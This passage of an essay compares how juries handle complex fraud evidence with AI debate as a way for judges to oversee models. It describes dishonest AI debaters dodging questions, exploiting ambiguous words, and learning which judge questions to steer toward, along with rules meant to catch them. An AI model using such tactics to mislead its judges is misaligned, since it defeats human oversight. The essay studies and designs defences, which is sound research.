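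AI developers are better placed than those defence lawyers were, because they can record every document a debater opens and every message it exchanges with another model, then compare these records with what it told the judge. A court had to rely on Rowe to hand over his own texts. Such records would show where a debater got its claims, but not whether the claims are true.

### Meetings, joint questioning and neutral experts

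English criminal courts can order opposing experts to meet before the trial and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In the warehouse case, the accountants would probably agree on how many pumps were in the building and what the accounting rule requires. They might disagree only about whether the customers had a genuine reason to leave the pumps there, and the jury could then concentrate on that question.

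In the 2016 LIBOR trial, the judge encouraged the two sides to agree on a glossary of banking terms, and the jurors had a copy. Jurors don't have to trust either side's expert about a definition that both sides accept. The Court of Appeal mentioned the glossary when explaining why the failings of Rowe, the prosecution's expert, had not made the conviction unsafe. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how much the glossary improved the jurors' understanding.

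Some courts also question experts together, a practice known as concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The trial judge goes through the experts' disagreements one by one, and the experts can respond to each other directly. This mostly happens in civil cases without a jury, where the judge leading the discussion also decides the case. In a jury trial, jurors would depend on someone else to ask their questions.

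For jury trials, Diamond recommends a simpler option, which is to have the opposing experts testify one after the other. Otherwise jurors may hear them days or weeks apart and find it hard to compare them. AI debates already present the two sides together, but so did Levett and Kovera's experiment, and its participants still became more sceptical of both experts.

A court can instead appoint its own expert. *The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence* (Grenier, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) examined whether jurors would rubber-stamp such an expert's conclusion. Jurors moved toward the expert's view, depending on how credible they found the expert. They considered whether the auditors had consulted a specialist only when the expert said the auditors had not been negligent. A neutral expert's finding of negligence can therefore make jurors less attentive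 to the facts.

The equivalent in AI debate would be a third model that advises the judge. If the judge defers to it, the outcome depends on whether that model is right, and the debate adds little. The judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment deferred in this way when two models agreed on an answer.

Another possibility is to hire an expert without revealing which side is paying. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* cites earlier research in which mock jurors in a medical malpractice case found such an expert more credible and voted more often for the side that used one. This added credibility helps the jury only if these experts are also more likely to be right.

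### Testing whether a judge is discerning or just sceptical

The research on opposing experts suggests measuring a judge's overall trust in AI debaters separately from the judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones. If the judge accepts a share $h$ of true claims and a share $f$ of false claims, average trust is $(h+f)/2$ and discrimination is $h-f$. In the invented example below, adding an opponent lowers average trust without improving discrimination.

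| | No opponent | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted ($h$) | 70% | 50% |
| False claims accepted ($f$) | 60% | 40% |
| Average trust | 65% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 10 points |
| Accuracy if 80% of claims are false | 46% | 58% |
| Accuracy if half are false | 55% | 55% |
| Accuracy if 20% are false | 64% | 52% |

A researcher would conclude that debate works if they tested this judge mostly on false claims, and that it does harm if they tested mostly on true ones. Neither result would show whether the opponent helps the judge recognise a false claim.

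Distrust matters most when the judge can reject every answer, as in the experiments where a critic attacks a single solution. In Wells and colleagues' work, the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions as the critic trained. A judge who must choose between two answers can't reject both, so if they distrust both debaters equally, they have to guess or go by style.

If the debaters began by listing the claims they agree on, the judge would have less to assess. But two copies of the same model may share a mistake, and neither would then challenge it, so the overseer should check a random sample of the agreed claims. A debater could also dispute obvious facts to wear the judge down. The rules might therefore let the overseer check some disputed claims too, and penalise a debater who contested a plainly true one.

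Debaters should support the claims still in dispute with something the judge can inspect. Verified quotations already let the judge check the wording of a text. A debater in the warehouse case could go further, much like the expert with the visual demonstration, by showing the judge the stock record for a particular pump, the blank space where the customer's name should be, and the condition in the accounting rule that the missing name violates. The judge can see that the name is missing without trusting either debater. A customer's reason for leaving its pumps in the warehouse is harder to show this way.

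## Which aids improve a lay judge's understanding?

A court can give jurors notebooks, glossaries, charts or a written list of questions without changing the evidence or replacing the jury. Honess, Levi and Charman (1998) simulated the Maxwell trial and concluded, in *Juror competence in processing complex information*, that ordinary people can reach a competent verdict in a complex fraud case with "some screening and focused assistance".

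It matters whether an aid helps jurors remember what they heard, understand it well enough to explain it, or apply the legal test correctly to the evidence. In the warehouse case, a juror might remember that the company needed a genuine reason for keeping the pumps, and be able to explain what that means, but still misapply the test by accepting a storage request that the finance director himself had drafted for the customer.

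Chalmers and Leverick (2018), in *Methods of Conveying Information to Jurors*, reviewed the research on eight aids for the Scottish Government. They found good support for taking notes, explaining the law before the evidence, and giving jurors the law in plain language and in writing. They found much less support for transcripts or for letting jurors ask questions. Most of the evidence comes from mock trials of three hours or less, so it is a weaker guide to what helps jurors ten weeks into a long trial.

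### Notes and transcripts

Horowitz and Bordens (2002) showed 576 people a civil trial lasting about an hour and let half of the juries take notes. After the verdict, they collected the notes and asked each juror to recall as much as possible. The note-takers recalled more relevant facts than the other jurors, so writing things down seems to help even if nobody rereads the notes. Other experiments found that people remember even more if they can keep their notes.

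A structured notebook helps people remember a trial better than blank paper does. Hope, Eales and Mirashi (2014) gave some people a notebook with a section for each witness's main testimony and cross-examination, each side's speeches and the judge's directions. The study had only 58 participants and used a 35-minute trial video. Those with the notebook remembered significantly more than those with blank paper, who did only slightly better than people without notes. The three groups gave similar answers when asked how well they could recall the trial.

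Results from real courtrooms are less encouraging. In an experiment that Heuer and Penrod published in 1988, 29 Wisconsin judges randomly chose which of their juries could take notes. The 172 jurors who took notes did no better on multiple-choice tests of memory and understanding than jurors who took none. But jurors no longer had their notes when they took the tests, on average two days after the trial, and they could take them at home.

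Heuer and Penrod then ran a larger experiment, covering 160 trials in 33 American states, and had jurors answer questions before they left the courtroom. This time they asked jurors only how well they thought they remembered the evidence. Note-takers and other jurors gave similar answers, but so did the people in the notebook experiment, whose memories differed. So the courtroom experiments don't give much reason to doubt the mock trials. The courtroom experiments also suggest that jurors don't tire of taking notes, since they wrote proportionally more about the defence case, which comes last.

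Taking notes seems to improve understanding less. In *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) showed 480 people a trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA evidence. According to the Scottish Government review, 92% of those who took notes found them helpful, but they understood the DNA evidence no better than those who didn't, possibly because jurors can write down a statistic correctly without knowing what it means.

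One experiment did find that notes help people apply the law. Horowitz and ForsterLee (2001) used a civil trial with four plaintiffs, written so that the law gave a correct answer about who should receive compensation and how much. Juries with notes were better at reaching that answer. Juries with a full transcript recalled the evidence about as well as the note-takers, but the transcript did not help them decide correctly. The researchers suspected that the transcript was too long to search, whereas a juror's own notes were more focused.

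The only other experiment on full transcripts supports the same conclusion. Kelly (2010) gave some students a transcript of a 55-minute trial and others a package that included a chronology, written directions and a flowchart. The students with the package remembered the facts better.

AI debates usually come with a complete transcript, which helps the judge if it is short enough to reread. If it ran to hundreds of pages, the judge would have the same problem as the jurors who had the evidence but couldn't find what they needed. A chronology linked to the transcript might help more than the transcript alone.

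Notes can also distort a group's discussion. In the New Zealand study of real trials, some jurors reported that people with few notes contributed less. A juror in New South Wales filled 17 exercise books and wanted the jury to work through all of them.

### Questions from jurors

Some American courts let jurors submit questions for witnesses. The trial judge reads each question first, and the lawyers can object to it. Most juries ask few questions, although critics worry that the practice will slow trials down. In Heuer and Penrod's Wisconsin experiment, jurors in 33 trials submitted 88 questions, fewer than three per trial. Lawyers objected to 15 of them, and the trial judges upheld every objection. In the national experiment, juries could ask questions in 71 trials, and they asked two or more an hour in only three of those trials.

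There is little evidence that experts' answers to jurors' questions improve understanding. Dann and colleagues let 20 of their mock juries take notes and question the DNA experts, and 14 asked questions. These juries understood the evidence no better than juries that could do neither. Perhaps they asked about the wrong things, since a juror who has misunderstood an expert without realising it has no reason to ask for an explanation.

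Jurors may also keep quiet when they know they are confused. Matthews, Hancock and Briggs (2004) interviewed 361 jurors from six English courts. Two-thirds had wanted to ask a question during the trial, but only half of these felt able to. Some thought asking would be embarrassing, particularly if someone read the question aloud in court. The judge of an AI debate could avoid this embarrassment by typing questions in private, but would still need to know what to ask.

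### Explaining the law before the evidence

Jurors usually hear a full explanation of the law only at the end of a trial, after they have had to guess which evidence would matter. Some courts also explain it at the start, which is called pre-instruction. ForsterLee and Horowitz (1997) tested this with 120 people and a 70-minute civil trial. Those who heard the law first remembered more of the evidence than those who heard it afterwards, and were better at telling strong claims from weak ones. Those who heard the law first and took notes did best. "Juror competence in civil trials" (ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, 1993), a less realistic study, had found the same benefit to memory.

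Some of the difference could come from a delay in testing. People who heard the law first could take the memory test as soon as the evidence ended, while the others had to listen to the directions before they took it.

Smith (1991) included a group that heard the law both before and after the evidence, as a real court would do it. Her 125 participants watched a two-and-a-half-hour murder trial. Everyone did poorly on tests of the law, but those who heard it twice did better than those who heard it only at the end. Hearing it only before the evidence made no difference, and no group remembered more of the evidence. Smith also checked whether early instruction made people decide too soon. Halfway through the trial, those who had heard the law were more likely to say they were undecided.

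When Heuer and Penrod tested early instruction in real Wisconsin trials, jurors in criminal trials understood the law a little better, though the difference was only marginally significant.

A long opening speech from the prosecution is no substitute for pre-instruction, because it explains what the prosecution wants the jury to believe rather than what the jury has to decide. In Counsel's *notes from the jury room (1)*, a juror who had worked in television describes a trial that began with two days of prosecution argument. The juror still felt that the evidence arrived like pieces of a jigsaw, with nobody showing the whole picture.

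This is easy to copy in an AI debate. A judge who reads the conditions for counting such sales before the warehouse debate begins can see that the accusation that the goods "never left the building" does not settle the dispute.

### Glossaries and summaries of evidence

In January 1986 the Roskill Committee published its report on fraud trials, along with a volume of four research studies on how to present information to juries in those trials. One of the studies was the 90-minute listening experiment, in which rest breaks did not help.

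Two years later, Parliament provided a legal basis for some aids to juries. Section 31 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* allows procedural rules to provide for two aids to help jurors with "complicated issues of fact or technical terms". One is a glossary, and the other is evidence "in any form", even if the material it comes from is itself admissible. Such a rule could let the prosecution in the warehouse case present a one-page schedule of the 400 pumps instead of the stock records behind it. Such rules can cover aids that the court requires as well as those it permits, so a trial judge could demand a glossary that neither side had offered.

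The case for glossaries rests mostly on common sense. The Scottish review does not include them among its eight aids. Dann and colleagues tested a notebook that contained a glossary, but it also contained a list of witnesses, and jurors rated the notebook much less helpful than taking notes.

Researchers could test a fraud glossary by adapting a recent experiment. Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026) describes how Olivia Bullock gave more than 1,000 people an expert's testimony from a fictional financial fraud trial. Some read a version with terms such as "fraudulent conveyances" and "escheatment reporting", and others read a version in ordinary words. Researchers could add a third group that reads the technical version with a glossary. If this group understood the testimony as well as the group that read ordinary words, experts could keep their precise terms. Otherwise,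 it would be better to make experts rewrite their testimony in ordinary words.

A glossary can define a term without clarifying the dispute. Accountants call the arrangement in the warehouse case a "bill-and-hold" sale, meaning that the seller bills a customer for goods it still holds. Knowing this makes the testimony easier for a juror to follow, but the juror still has to decide whether these customers had a genuine reason to leave their pumps with the seller.

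### Tables and charts

Jurors in a commercial fraud trial can face hundreds of numerical exhibits, including photocopied ledgers and large tables covering several years of business. *Numerical evidence in commercial fraud trials* (Wright, 1989) describes a three-month project to redesign such exhibits. The project showed that redesign could be worthwhile, but some of the new versions did less well than Wright had hoped on measures of how accurately people used them and what people thought of them. Someone who knows the figures well may be a poor judge of which layout will help a first-time reader.

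The format of evidence can also change which facts people rely on. In *Does Evidence Presentation Format Affect Judgment?*, people predicted marathon runners' finishing times from each runner's age, past results, training and motivation, shown as a table, a short text, a longer life story or one of five kinds of bar graph. The format affected how accurate their predictions were and how much weight they gave each kind of information.

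A chart could mislead the warehouse jury even if every number in it is correct. A chart of monthly sales for a single year would make December look like a suspicious peak. If the company's customers always order more in December, a chart comparing that December with earlier ones might make the same sales look ordinary. The jury would need both charts and an explanation of why they differ.

Computer animations may help people remember technical explanations. Morell (1999) had 126 students watch six minutes of expert testimony. Those who saw animations recalled it more accurately and in more detail, but diagrams alone made no significant difference. Six minutes of testimony outside a trial is a very limited test, and recalling an explanation doesn't show that someone can judge whether it is right.

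### Written directions

Written directions give jurors the trial judge's explanation of the law on paper. In the most realistic experiment, Thomas (2010) had 243 people called for jury service in Winchester watch an hour-long trial and then deliberate. Of those who only heard the law of self-defence explained, 31% correctly answered two questions about it. Of those who also received a written version, 48% did.

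Written directions also help jurors correct one another. The Arizona juries that Diamond and colleagues filmed deliberating all had written directions. 79% of what jurors said about the law was accurate, and other jurors corrected about half of the errors. In an earlier study by Ellsworth, mock jurors without written directions were wrong about half the time and corrected only 12% of the errors. The two studies used different cases and methods, so written directions may not explain the whole difference.

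Heuer and Penrod tested written directions in Wisconsin and found no improvement in understanding, although jurors said the directions were very helpful for settling disputes. As with notes, many jurors took the test days later.

A confusing direction is still confusing on paper, so it may need to be rewritten. Elwork, Alfini and Sales (1982) rewrote the directions for a trial about attempted murder and insanity, using shorter sentences, more common words and fewer negatives. Mock jurors answered 51% of questions correctly after hearing the original, 66% after the first rewrite and 80% after the second. These gains are larger than most other aids produce, although the original American directions were probably worse than many British ones. But Wiener and colleagues found no benefit from a simplified death penalty direction that was a single 52-word sentence.

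### Routes to verdict

A route to verdict replaces a general explanation of the law with a series of mostly factual questions, each of which leads to another question or to a verdict. A simplified one for the warehouse trial could ask:

1. Are you sure that the accounting rules did not allow the company to count these sales in December? If not, the verdict is not guilty. If you are, go to question 2.
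2. Are you sure that the finance director knew this when he booked them? If not, the verdict is not guilty. If you are, go to question 3.
3. Are you sure that ordinary decent people would call what he did dishonest? If not, the verdict is not guilty. If you are, the verdict is guilty.

A juror who follows these questions can't go straight from "they broke the rules" to "he is guilty".

Ede and Goodman-Delahunty (2013) showed 183 Australians an hour-long trial and gave each of them an ordinary written summary of the law, a route to verdict or neither. The summary helped people recognise correct statements of the law but did not help them with harder questions that required applying it. The route to verdict significantly improved answers to the harder questions but made little difference to the easier ones about recognising the law.

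Based on this and a few similar results, the Scottish Government review rates routes to verdict above written directions for helping jurors apply the law, but the evidence is weaker than that ranking suggests. In a study of 665 people by Wiener and colleagues, a route to verdict improved understanding but helped less than rewriting the directions in plain language. Kelly also found an improvement, but her participants received the route along with several other aids. Experiments by Ogloff and by Essex and Goodman-Delahunty found no benefit.

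Chalmers and Leverick discount these last two results, partly because the spoken directions did not explain how to use the route. This is fair, but the spoken directions in Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment had not been adapted to the route either. The positive result may still be right, since the law in Essex and Goodman-Delahunty's trial was easy enough for people to do well without help. It would be more convincing if it were replicated with a long case and a jury that deliberated.

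Some aids failed because jurors ignored them. Ogloff watched recordings of his mock juries and found that few were using the aid they had been given. Dann and colleagues gave 20 juries a checklist for working through the DNA evidence, but only seven used it at all. Two tried to follow it from start to finish, but both gave up about halfway when they started discussing related evidence.

Even a well-written route can introduce a bias. Suppose the judge of the warehouse debate must decide whether the company met all four of the accounting rule's conditions. Suppose also that the judge is right about each condition 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the company met all four, the judge will say so only 66% of the time, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. If it failed exactly one, the judge will wrongly approve the sales only 7% of the time, because the judge would have to miss the failure and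 get the other three right.

This kind of bias is acceptable in a criminal trial if the prosecution has to prove every step, but in an AI debate it would favor whichever debater needs to refute only one condition. The debaters could reduce the problem by agreeing on which conditions aren't in dispute. If that leaves only one disputed condition, the judge is right 90% of the time whichever debater is correct.

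### Who controls the aid?

Aids can help one side win as well as help jurors understand. Park and Feigenson (2013) had 567 students watch lawyers present a racial discrimination case, with PowerPoint slides for one side, both sides or neither. The slides helped students remember what the lawyers had said, especially when only one side used them. Slides also shifted liability decisions towards the side that used them. This may be partly because students remembered that side's case better, but they also rated lawyers who used slides as more competent and better prepared.

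In an Australian pilot study, juries that viewed exhibits on tablet computers convicted more often than juries without them. The researchers thought this might be because only the prosecution had visual evidence.

In English fraud cases, the prosecution drafts much of the material meant to help the jury, under the trial judge's supervision. Section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, on preparatory hearings, lets the judge order prosecutors to prepare their evidence and "other explanatory material" in a form likely to help a jury understand it. The prosecutors must then give it to the defendants before the trial. The judge can also order the prosecution to list the facts it thinks both sides should accept, and require the defendants to say how far they agree and why.

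That gives the defence time to find mistakes, but it still has to respond to a document the prosecution designed, which can leave out relevant facts without containing a false statement. A prosecution glossary could accurately define a bill-and-hold sale as "counting a sale before delivering the goods" but omit that the rules sometimes allow it. The one-page schedule of pumps might lack a column showing which customers had asked for storage.

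In Counsel's *notes from the jury room (2)*, the juror who compared the evidence to a jigsaw proposes that the two sides agree on a basic account of the facts and then each add their own interpretation. The court could also have done without a witness who spent a full day confirming that investigators had copied a database accurately. An agreed account would work well for company structures and stock counts, but not for the finance director's honesty, where a neutral account might have to leave out almost everything that matters.

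### Designing the judge's screen

In an AI debate, a chart or glossary from one debater is part of that debater's argument, and the screen should label it that way. The opponent needs to see it before the judge does, with space to correct a definition or add a missing column. Each figure in a table could link to its source record, so that a program could check the numbers as it checks quotations. The opponent would still have to find what the table leaves out. The overseer should write the route to verdict before the debate starts, because a debater could choose questions that favour its own answer.

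The table lists possible features and the evidence behind each one.

| Feature | What it could improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the standard of proof, shown before the first speech | Understanding and application | Inferred from juries |
| A notes panel with a section for each disputed claim | Memory | Inferred from juries |
| A chronology linked to the transcript | Finding evidence | Inferred from juries; AI debates already supply transcripts |
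| A box for questions to the debaters | Unclear | Tried in AI experiments; mock jurors understood no better |
| A glossary that both debaters accept | Following technical terms | Inferred from court practice |
| Tables with links to the original records | Use of figures | Inferred from fraud exhibits, where some redesigns disappointed |
| A short series of questions leading to the decision | Application | Inferred from juries, with mixed results |
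| Automatic checks of quotations | Spotting invented evidence | Used in AI debates with human and AI judges |
| A word limit for debaters | Resistance to long, aggressive arguments | Tested in AI debates with AI judges only |
| A search for the point that causes the disagreement | Focus | Tested with AI judges, who mostly accepted whatever the models agreed on |

Features based on what helps juries might not suit AI judges. A model that can reread a whole transcript in seconds probably gains little from taking notes. It might gain more from answering a series of questions, since some weak AI judges stopped checking solutions themselves after reading a critic's opinion. The interface could require the judge to record its own answer on each disputed condition, with the evidence for it, before giving a verdict. This would also keep judges from setting the checklist aside, as the mock juries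 tended to do.

A developer could test these features one at a time on questions with known answers, giving some judges the feature and others the same screen without it. The developer should report results separately for debates where the honest side had the simpler case and debates where it had the more complicated one, because a word limit or a short list of questions might raise average accuracy while hurting a debater in the finance director's position.

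The test would also need repeating after the debaters had trained with the new screen. Each jury trial has its own route to verdict, but if thousands of AI debates use the same questions, training can teach a debater which one judges most often get wrong. The debater can then steer every dispute to that question.

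## Should the case be spoken, written or open to questions?

Even with notebooks, glossaries and routes to verdict, an English trial still consists of witnesses speaking, lawyers questioning them and jurors listening. This follows from the orality principle. Auld's (2001) review of the criminal courts defined it as the rule that witnesses should normally give evidence on disputed matters aloud in court, from their own direct knowledge.

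Many courts in continental Europe rely more on a written file than English courts do. Police, prosecutors or an investigating judge collect statements and reports before the trial, and the trial judge reads them and then leads the questioning. Witnesses may still come to court, but the judge already knows roughly what they will say. English jurors arrive knowing nothing about the case and don't normally get the witnesses' written statements.

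### Why courts prefer live witnesses

Live evidence lets jurors watch the witness. *Closed-Circuit Television Testimony* quotes a 1987 Australian judgment that calls the atmosphere of a live trial "often critical to the jury's estimate of the witness". Spoken evidence also lets people in the public gallery hear the case against the defendant, while written evidence may not be public.

The other main reason is that a lawyer can challenge a witness on the spot. According to a lecture from Gresham College (2023), English lawyers see cross-examination as a vital way of getting to the truth and as the witness's chance to answer criticism.

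2 Hare Court (2025), a barristers' chambers, describes a case in which a panel relied on a nurse's written statement, although she had not backed it up when questioned live. A judge ruled that this was a mistake because it undermined the accused woman's right to cross-examine the nurse. On another charge, CCTV footage contradicted the nurses' accounts, and the panel never considered whether that cast doubt on their claims about events that were not on camera.

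### A rule made for short trials

Henry (1991), a High Court judge who had dealt with the first Guinness fraud trial, argued in *Serious Fraud, Long Trials and Criminal Justice* that the oral tradition worked well when trials were short and still works for simple ones. By then, photocopiers had filled long trials with documents, and advocates habitually went through them in detail. He recalled a civil case in which a bank director spent six weeks in the witness box and added little to what the documents already showed. He had also heard of a fraud trial in Hong Kong where prosecutors spent three months calling evidence to trace money through bank accounts, and the defence challenged none of it in cross-examination.

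A judge sitting without a jury can read the documents outside court, but jurors have to listen while a lawyer takes them through each one, unless the two sides have agreed on a summary. Jurors can't slow the lawyer down or go back over something, and neither could the volunteers who listened to 90 minutes of a real fraud trial for the Roskill Committee. In the warehouse case, a juror who hears a customer's storage request from 12 December may want to check when the company realised it would miss its forecast, but by the time the juror finds the right email, the lawyer will be two documents further on.

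This problem can arise even without a very long trial. Henry quotes a 1935 judgment that set aside a civil jury's verdict after a trial of 14 and a half days. The jury in the case he compares it with sat for 253 days. In the 1935 judgment, Viscount Sankey said that the jurors could not have kept all the facts in their minds, and that they would have decided differently with the transcript and letters in front of them, as the appeal judges had. He may have been too hopeful about the transcript, since full transcripts did not help mock juries reach the right decision.

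### Settling the issues before the jury arrives

The Roskill Committee wanted the two sides to work out what they disagreed about before the jury heard any evidence. Its *Summary of Report* called for pre-trial reviews with "teeth", new rules of evidence, and a requirement that the defence reveal its case once the prosecution had disclosed its own. Most of these proposals took effect, according to the Fraud Advisory Panel (2006). The main exceptions were an independent Fraud Commission and the removal of juries from the most complex cases.

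The Criminal Justice Act 1987 created the preparatory hearing to identify the issues that matter to the verdict, help the jury understand them, speed up the trial and help the judge manage it. The judge can order the prosecution to provide a case statement that sets out the main facts, the witnesses and exhibits that support them, the law the prosecution relies on and what follows from these for each charge. The judge can then order the defence to describe its case in general terms, list its main disagreements with the prosecution and raise any legal objections.

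In the warehouse case, the finance director might have to say whether he disputes the accounting, denies knowing about it, or both. If he only denies knowing about it, the jury might not need to hear most of the two accountants' evidence.

Henry thought preparatory hearings were potentially vital but "fatally flawed for lack of any real teeth". A defendant who departed from his statement, or had never properly disclosed his defence, risked only critical comments at the end of the trial. These comments worked only if the delay made it seem that he had invented his story, and often it seemed that his lawyers had just wanted to surprise the prosecution. Defendants therefore treated the order to disclose as voluntary.

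Even a full defence statement did little to help the jury, because unless the defendant departed from it, nobody could tell the jurors what it said without his consent. The jurors might therefore have to guess what was in dispute even when the judge knew exactly. The defence also had little reason to admit obvious facts, because it lost nothing by making the prosecution prove them.

After these reforms, the jury stage of serious fraud trials still took between seven and 18 months. That is disappointing, though nobody knows how long the trials would have lasted without the hearings. Henry thought four months was enough for all but exceptional cases. He wanted the judge to open the trial by giving jurors a list of the issues for each defendant and each charge, and then to summarise the evidence on each issue as the trial went on. He expected defendants to disclose more under this system, since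 they would want the judge to present their case properly and jurors would notice if their case changed.

Parliament has since strengthened the rules. A 1996 Act generally requires defendants in Crown Court trials to give a defence statement, and allows jurors to draw conclusions if they don't.

### One juror's account

The anonymous juror who wrote in Counsel that the evidence was like a jigsaw sat through almost three months of a Serious Fraud Office prosecution. The jurors had laptops with about 1,500 exhibits, many of them 20 or 30 pages long. If only half of the exhibits were 20 pages long, that half alone contained 15,000 pages. Reading those pages at two minutes each would take 500 hours, but a court sitting four and a half hours a day hears fewer than 300 hours of a case in three months.

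The court gave the jurors no time to examine the exhibits, and they had to ask to look at them over lunch. Lawyers also showed them documents from two other sets, but only on screens the lawyers controlled. Barristers hurried through chains of emails, picking out key phrases, and the jurors couldn't go back to check the dates. Many of the emails had unexplained redactions.

Witnesses described events from more than a decade earlier, using statements they had made seven or eight years before. One witness remembered almost nothing. For about 90% of his evidence, the prosecution barrister summarised his statement and he answered "Yes". The juror thought it would have been much clearer to read the statement aloud and then allow any necessary cross-examination.

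This is one person's recollection, and the other jurors may have found the evidence easier to follow. The juror could not describe the deliberations. The jury convicted unanimously, so its members evidently felt sure despite the gaps. The account is most useful for its practical details, such as who controlled the screens, because these don't depend on how well the juror understood the case.

### Is it worth seeing the witness?

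The juror accepted that a jury needs to see some witnesses, such as someone who provides an alibi, but saw no need to see witnesses who gave undisputed technical evidence. Research on lie detection suggests that watching people doesn't help much even when their honesty is in doubt.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which more than 24,000 participants tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies but mistook 39% of true statements for lies. If half of all witnesses lied and jurors judged them as accurately as these participants did, about 55% of the witnesses jurors thought dishonest would be lying, since $0.47/(0.47+0.39) \approx 0.55$.

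Jurors have more to go on than these participants did, because they have weeks to compare testimony with documents and with other witnesses. That is a reason to trust those comparisons, but it doesn't make a witness's face more reliable as evidence. Bond and DePaulo also found that people seem more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them. An honest finance director on trial for fraud may therefore seem deceptive to the jury.

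### What cross-examination adds

Cross-examination doesn't depend on demeanour, because jurors could notice a contradiction by reading the questions and answers. The two sides can also question witnesses before the trial. Jackson (2023) argued in *Rethinking the orality/confrontation paradigm in a world of remote evidence* for taking more testimony early, including recorded cross-examination, as long as defendants can still testify in front of whoever decides the facts. Earlier testimony could have helped in the juror's case, where witnesses had years to forget.

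There is less evidence than one might expect that cross-examination brings out the truth. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), a trainee barrister cross-examined adults about a staged crime they had watched on video some weeks earlier. Their accounts became less accurate, as earlier studies had found with children. Leading questions can make an honest witness abandon a correct answer. This may be less of a risk for an accountant with the stock records open than for someone relying on memory.

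Cross-examination seems to work best when the questioner already has proof. Rowe, the LIBOR expert, admitted the limits of his knowledge only once the defence had his messages. The experiments on flawed research fit this pattern, since cross-examination exposed a missing control group but not subtler faults.

It can also take a long time. Henry mentions a trial in which the prosecution opened its case in six minutes and its witness gave evidence for an hour. The defendant represented himself, and the trial lasted 38 days.

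### Reading and listening

Experiments on persuasion give a more direct reason to put complicated evidence in writing. Chaiken and Eagly (1976), in *Communication modality as a determinant of message persuasiveness and message comprehensibility*, presented an easy and a difficult message as text, audio or video. People understood the difficult message better and found it more persuasive when they read it. They understood the easy one equally well in every format, but found it most persuasive on video.

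If this holds in court, speech favours the side with the simpler story. "They booked sales for goods that never left the building" works well aloud, while the finance director's explanation of the accounting rule would do better on paper.

*Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2022) combined 46 studies and found almost no overall difference in comprehension between reading and listening. Readers did slightly better when they could set their own pace. They had a clearer advantage on questions that required them to draw inferences, as jurors must when they decide what a finance director knew.

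Replacing speech with a written file would create a different problem, because few jurors could read 15,000 pages. In fraud trials, it would be better to put undisputed evidence into short written statements and keep live questioning for the points in dispute. Preparatory hearings would then matter even more, because someone has to establish which points are disputed.

### Holding a debater to its earlier answers

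AI debates are usually written, so judges can read at their own pace and have no speaker's face or voice to misread, though writing style can still mislead them. The transcript is a complete record that anyone can inspect later, which provides some of the openness that courts get from public hearings.

Debaters can still dodge questions in writing. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems in front of non-expert judges. One problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. Even clever, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the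 right answer. The researchers were aiming for more than 90% accuracy in ten minutes.

They then made debaters focus on one claim at a time, but this led to arguments about what words meant. Suppose a debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10, with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the opponent attacks either claim alone, the debater can defend it by saying that "between" includes 5, so the first range contains 2, 3 and 5 and the second contains 5 and 7. But together the two claims count 5 twice.

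The researchers' solution was a cross-examination rule:

1. A debater chooses something the opponent said earlier and writes a short question about it.
2. A copy of the opponent from that earlier moment answers, without knowing what has happened since.
3. The debater can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, of copies that can't communicate with each other.
4. The debater can show the judge one of these questions with its answer.

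The dishonest debater now has to choose a meaning before knowing which claim the opponent will attack. If its copies say that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the opponent attacks the second claim, because only 7 is left. If they say it includes 5, the opponent points out that the two ranges overlap. If the copies disagree, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

The word "ready" could cause the same trouble in the warehouse debate. A debater might say that all 400 pumps were ready, meaning that the factory had finished them. It might also say that a company may count pumps that are ready, meaning packed and set aside for a particular customer. When questioned, an earlier copy of the debater would have to say which meaning it intended. The judge doesn't have to read all of the questioning, because it happens outside the main debate.

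Human debaters have no earlier copies of themselves, so the researchers also designed a version for teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of a statement, that debater's absent partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question as the debater. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from the absent partner. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger's team, because it suggests that the debater's answer changed to suit the argument.

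In theory, again assuming perfect debaters, the rule extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems for which even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially many steps. Barnes and colleagues found the rule promising in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

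A contradiction between copies of an AI debater is better evidence than a contradiction in court, where a witness may have forgotten details over the years. But AI models can answer the same question differently by chance. If an honest debater gives a careless answer one time in twenty, an opponent who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer, since $1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. The opponent could then show the judge only that answer. Seeing all ten would help the judge recognize an isolated slip.

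### Letting the judge ask questions

Under the cross-examination rule, debaters ask the questions. Khan and colleagues tested whether it helps to let judges ask their own. In one version of their story experiments, human judges read a finished debate. In another, they could comment after each round, ask for clarification and question either debater. Judges were equally accurate in both versions.

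The researchers found this surprising, because judges who ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Their analysis of the errors suggests an explanation. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which better passage to ask for.

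Jurors face the same difficulty. According to the second part of the account in Counsel, the jury in the Serious Fraud Office case sent questions to the judge, who mostly answered that there was no evidence on the matter. When the jurors asked what fraud meant, they received the wording of the Act, which they already had. The juror suggested that a court-appointed accountant could sit with the jury and answer factual questions. An accountant could notice a misunderstanding behind a question, which a reply limited to the evidence would leave uncorrected.

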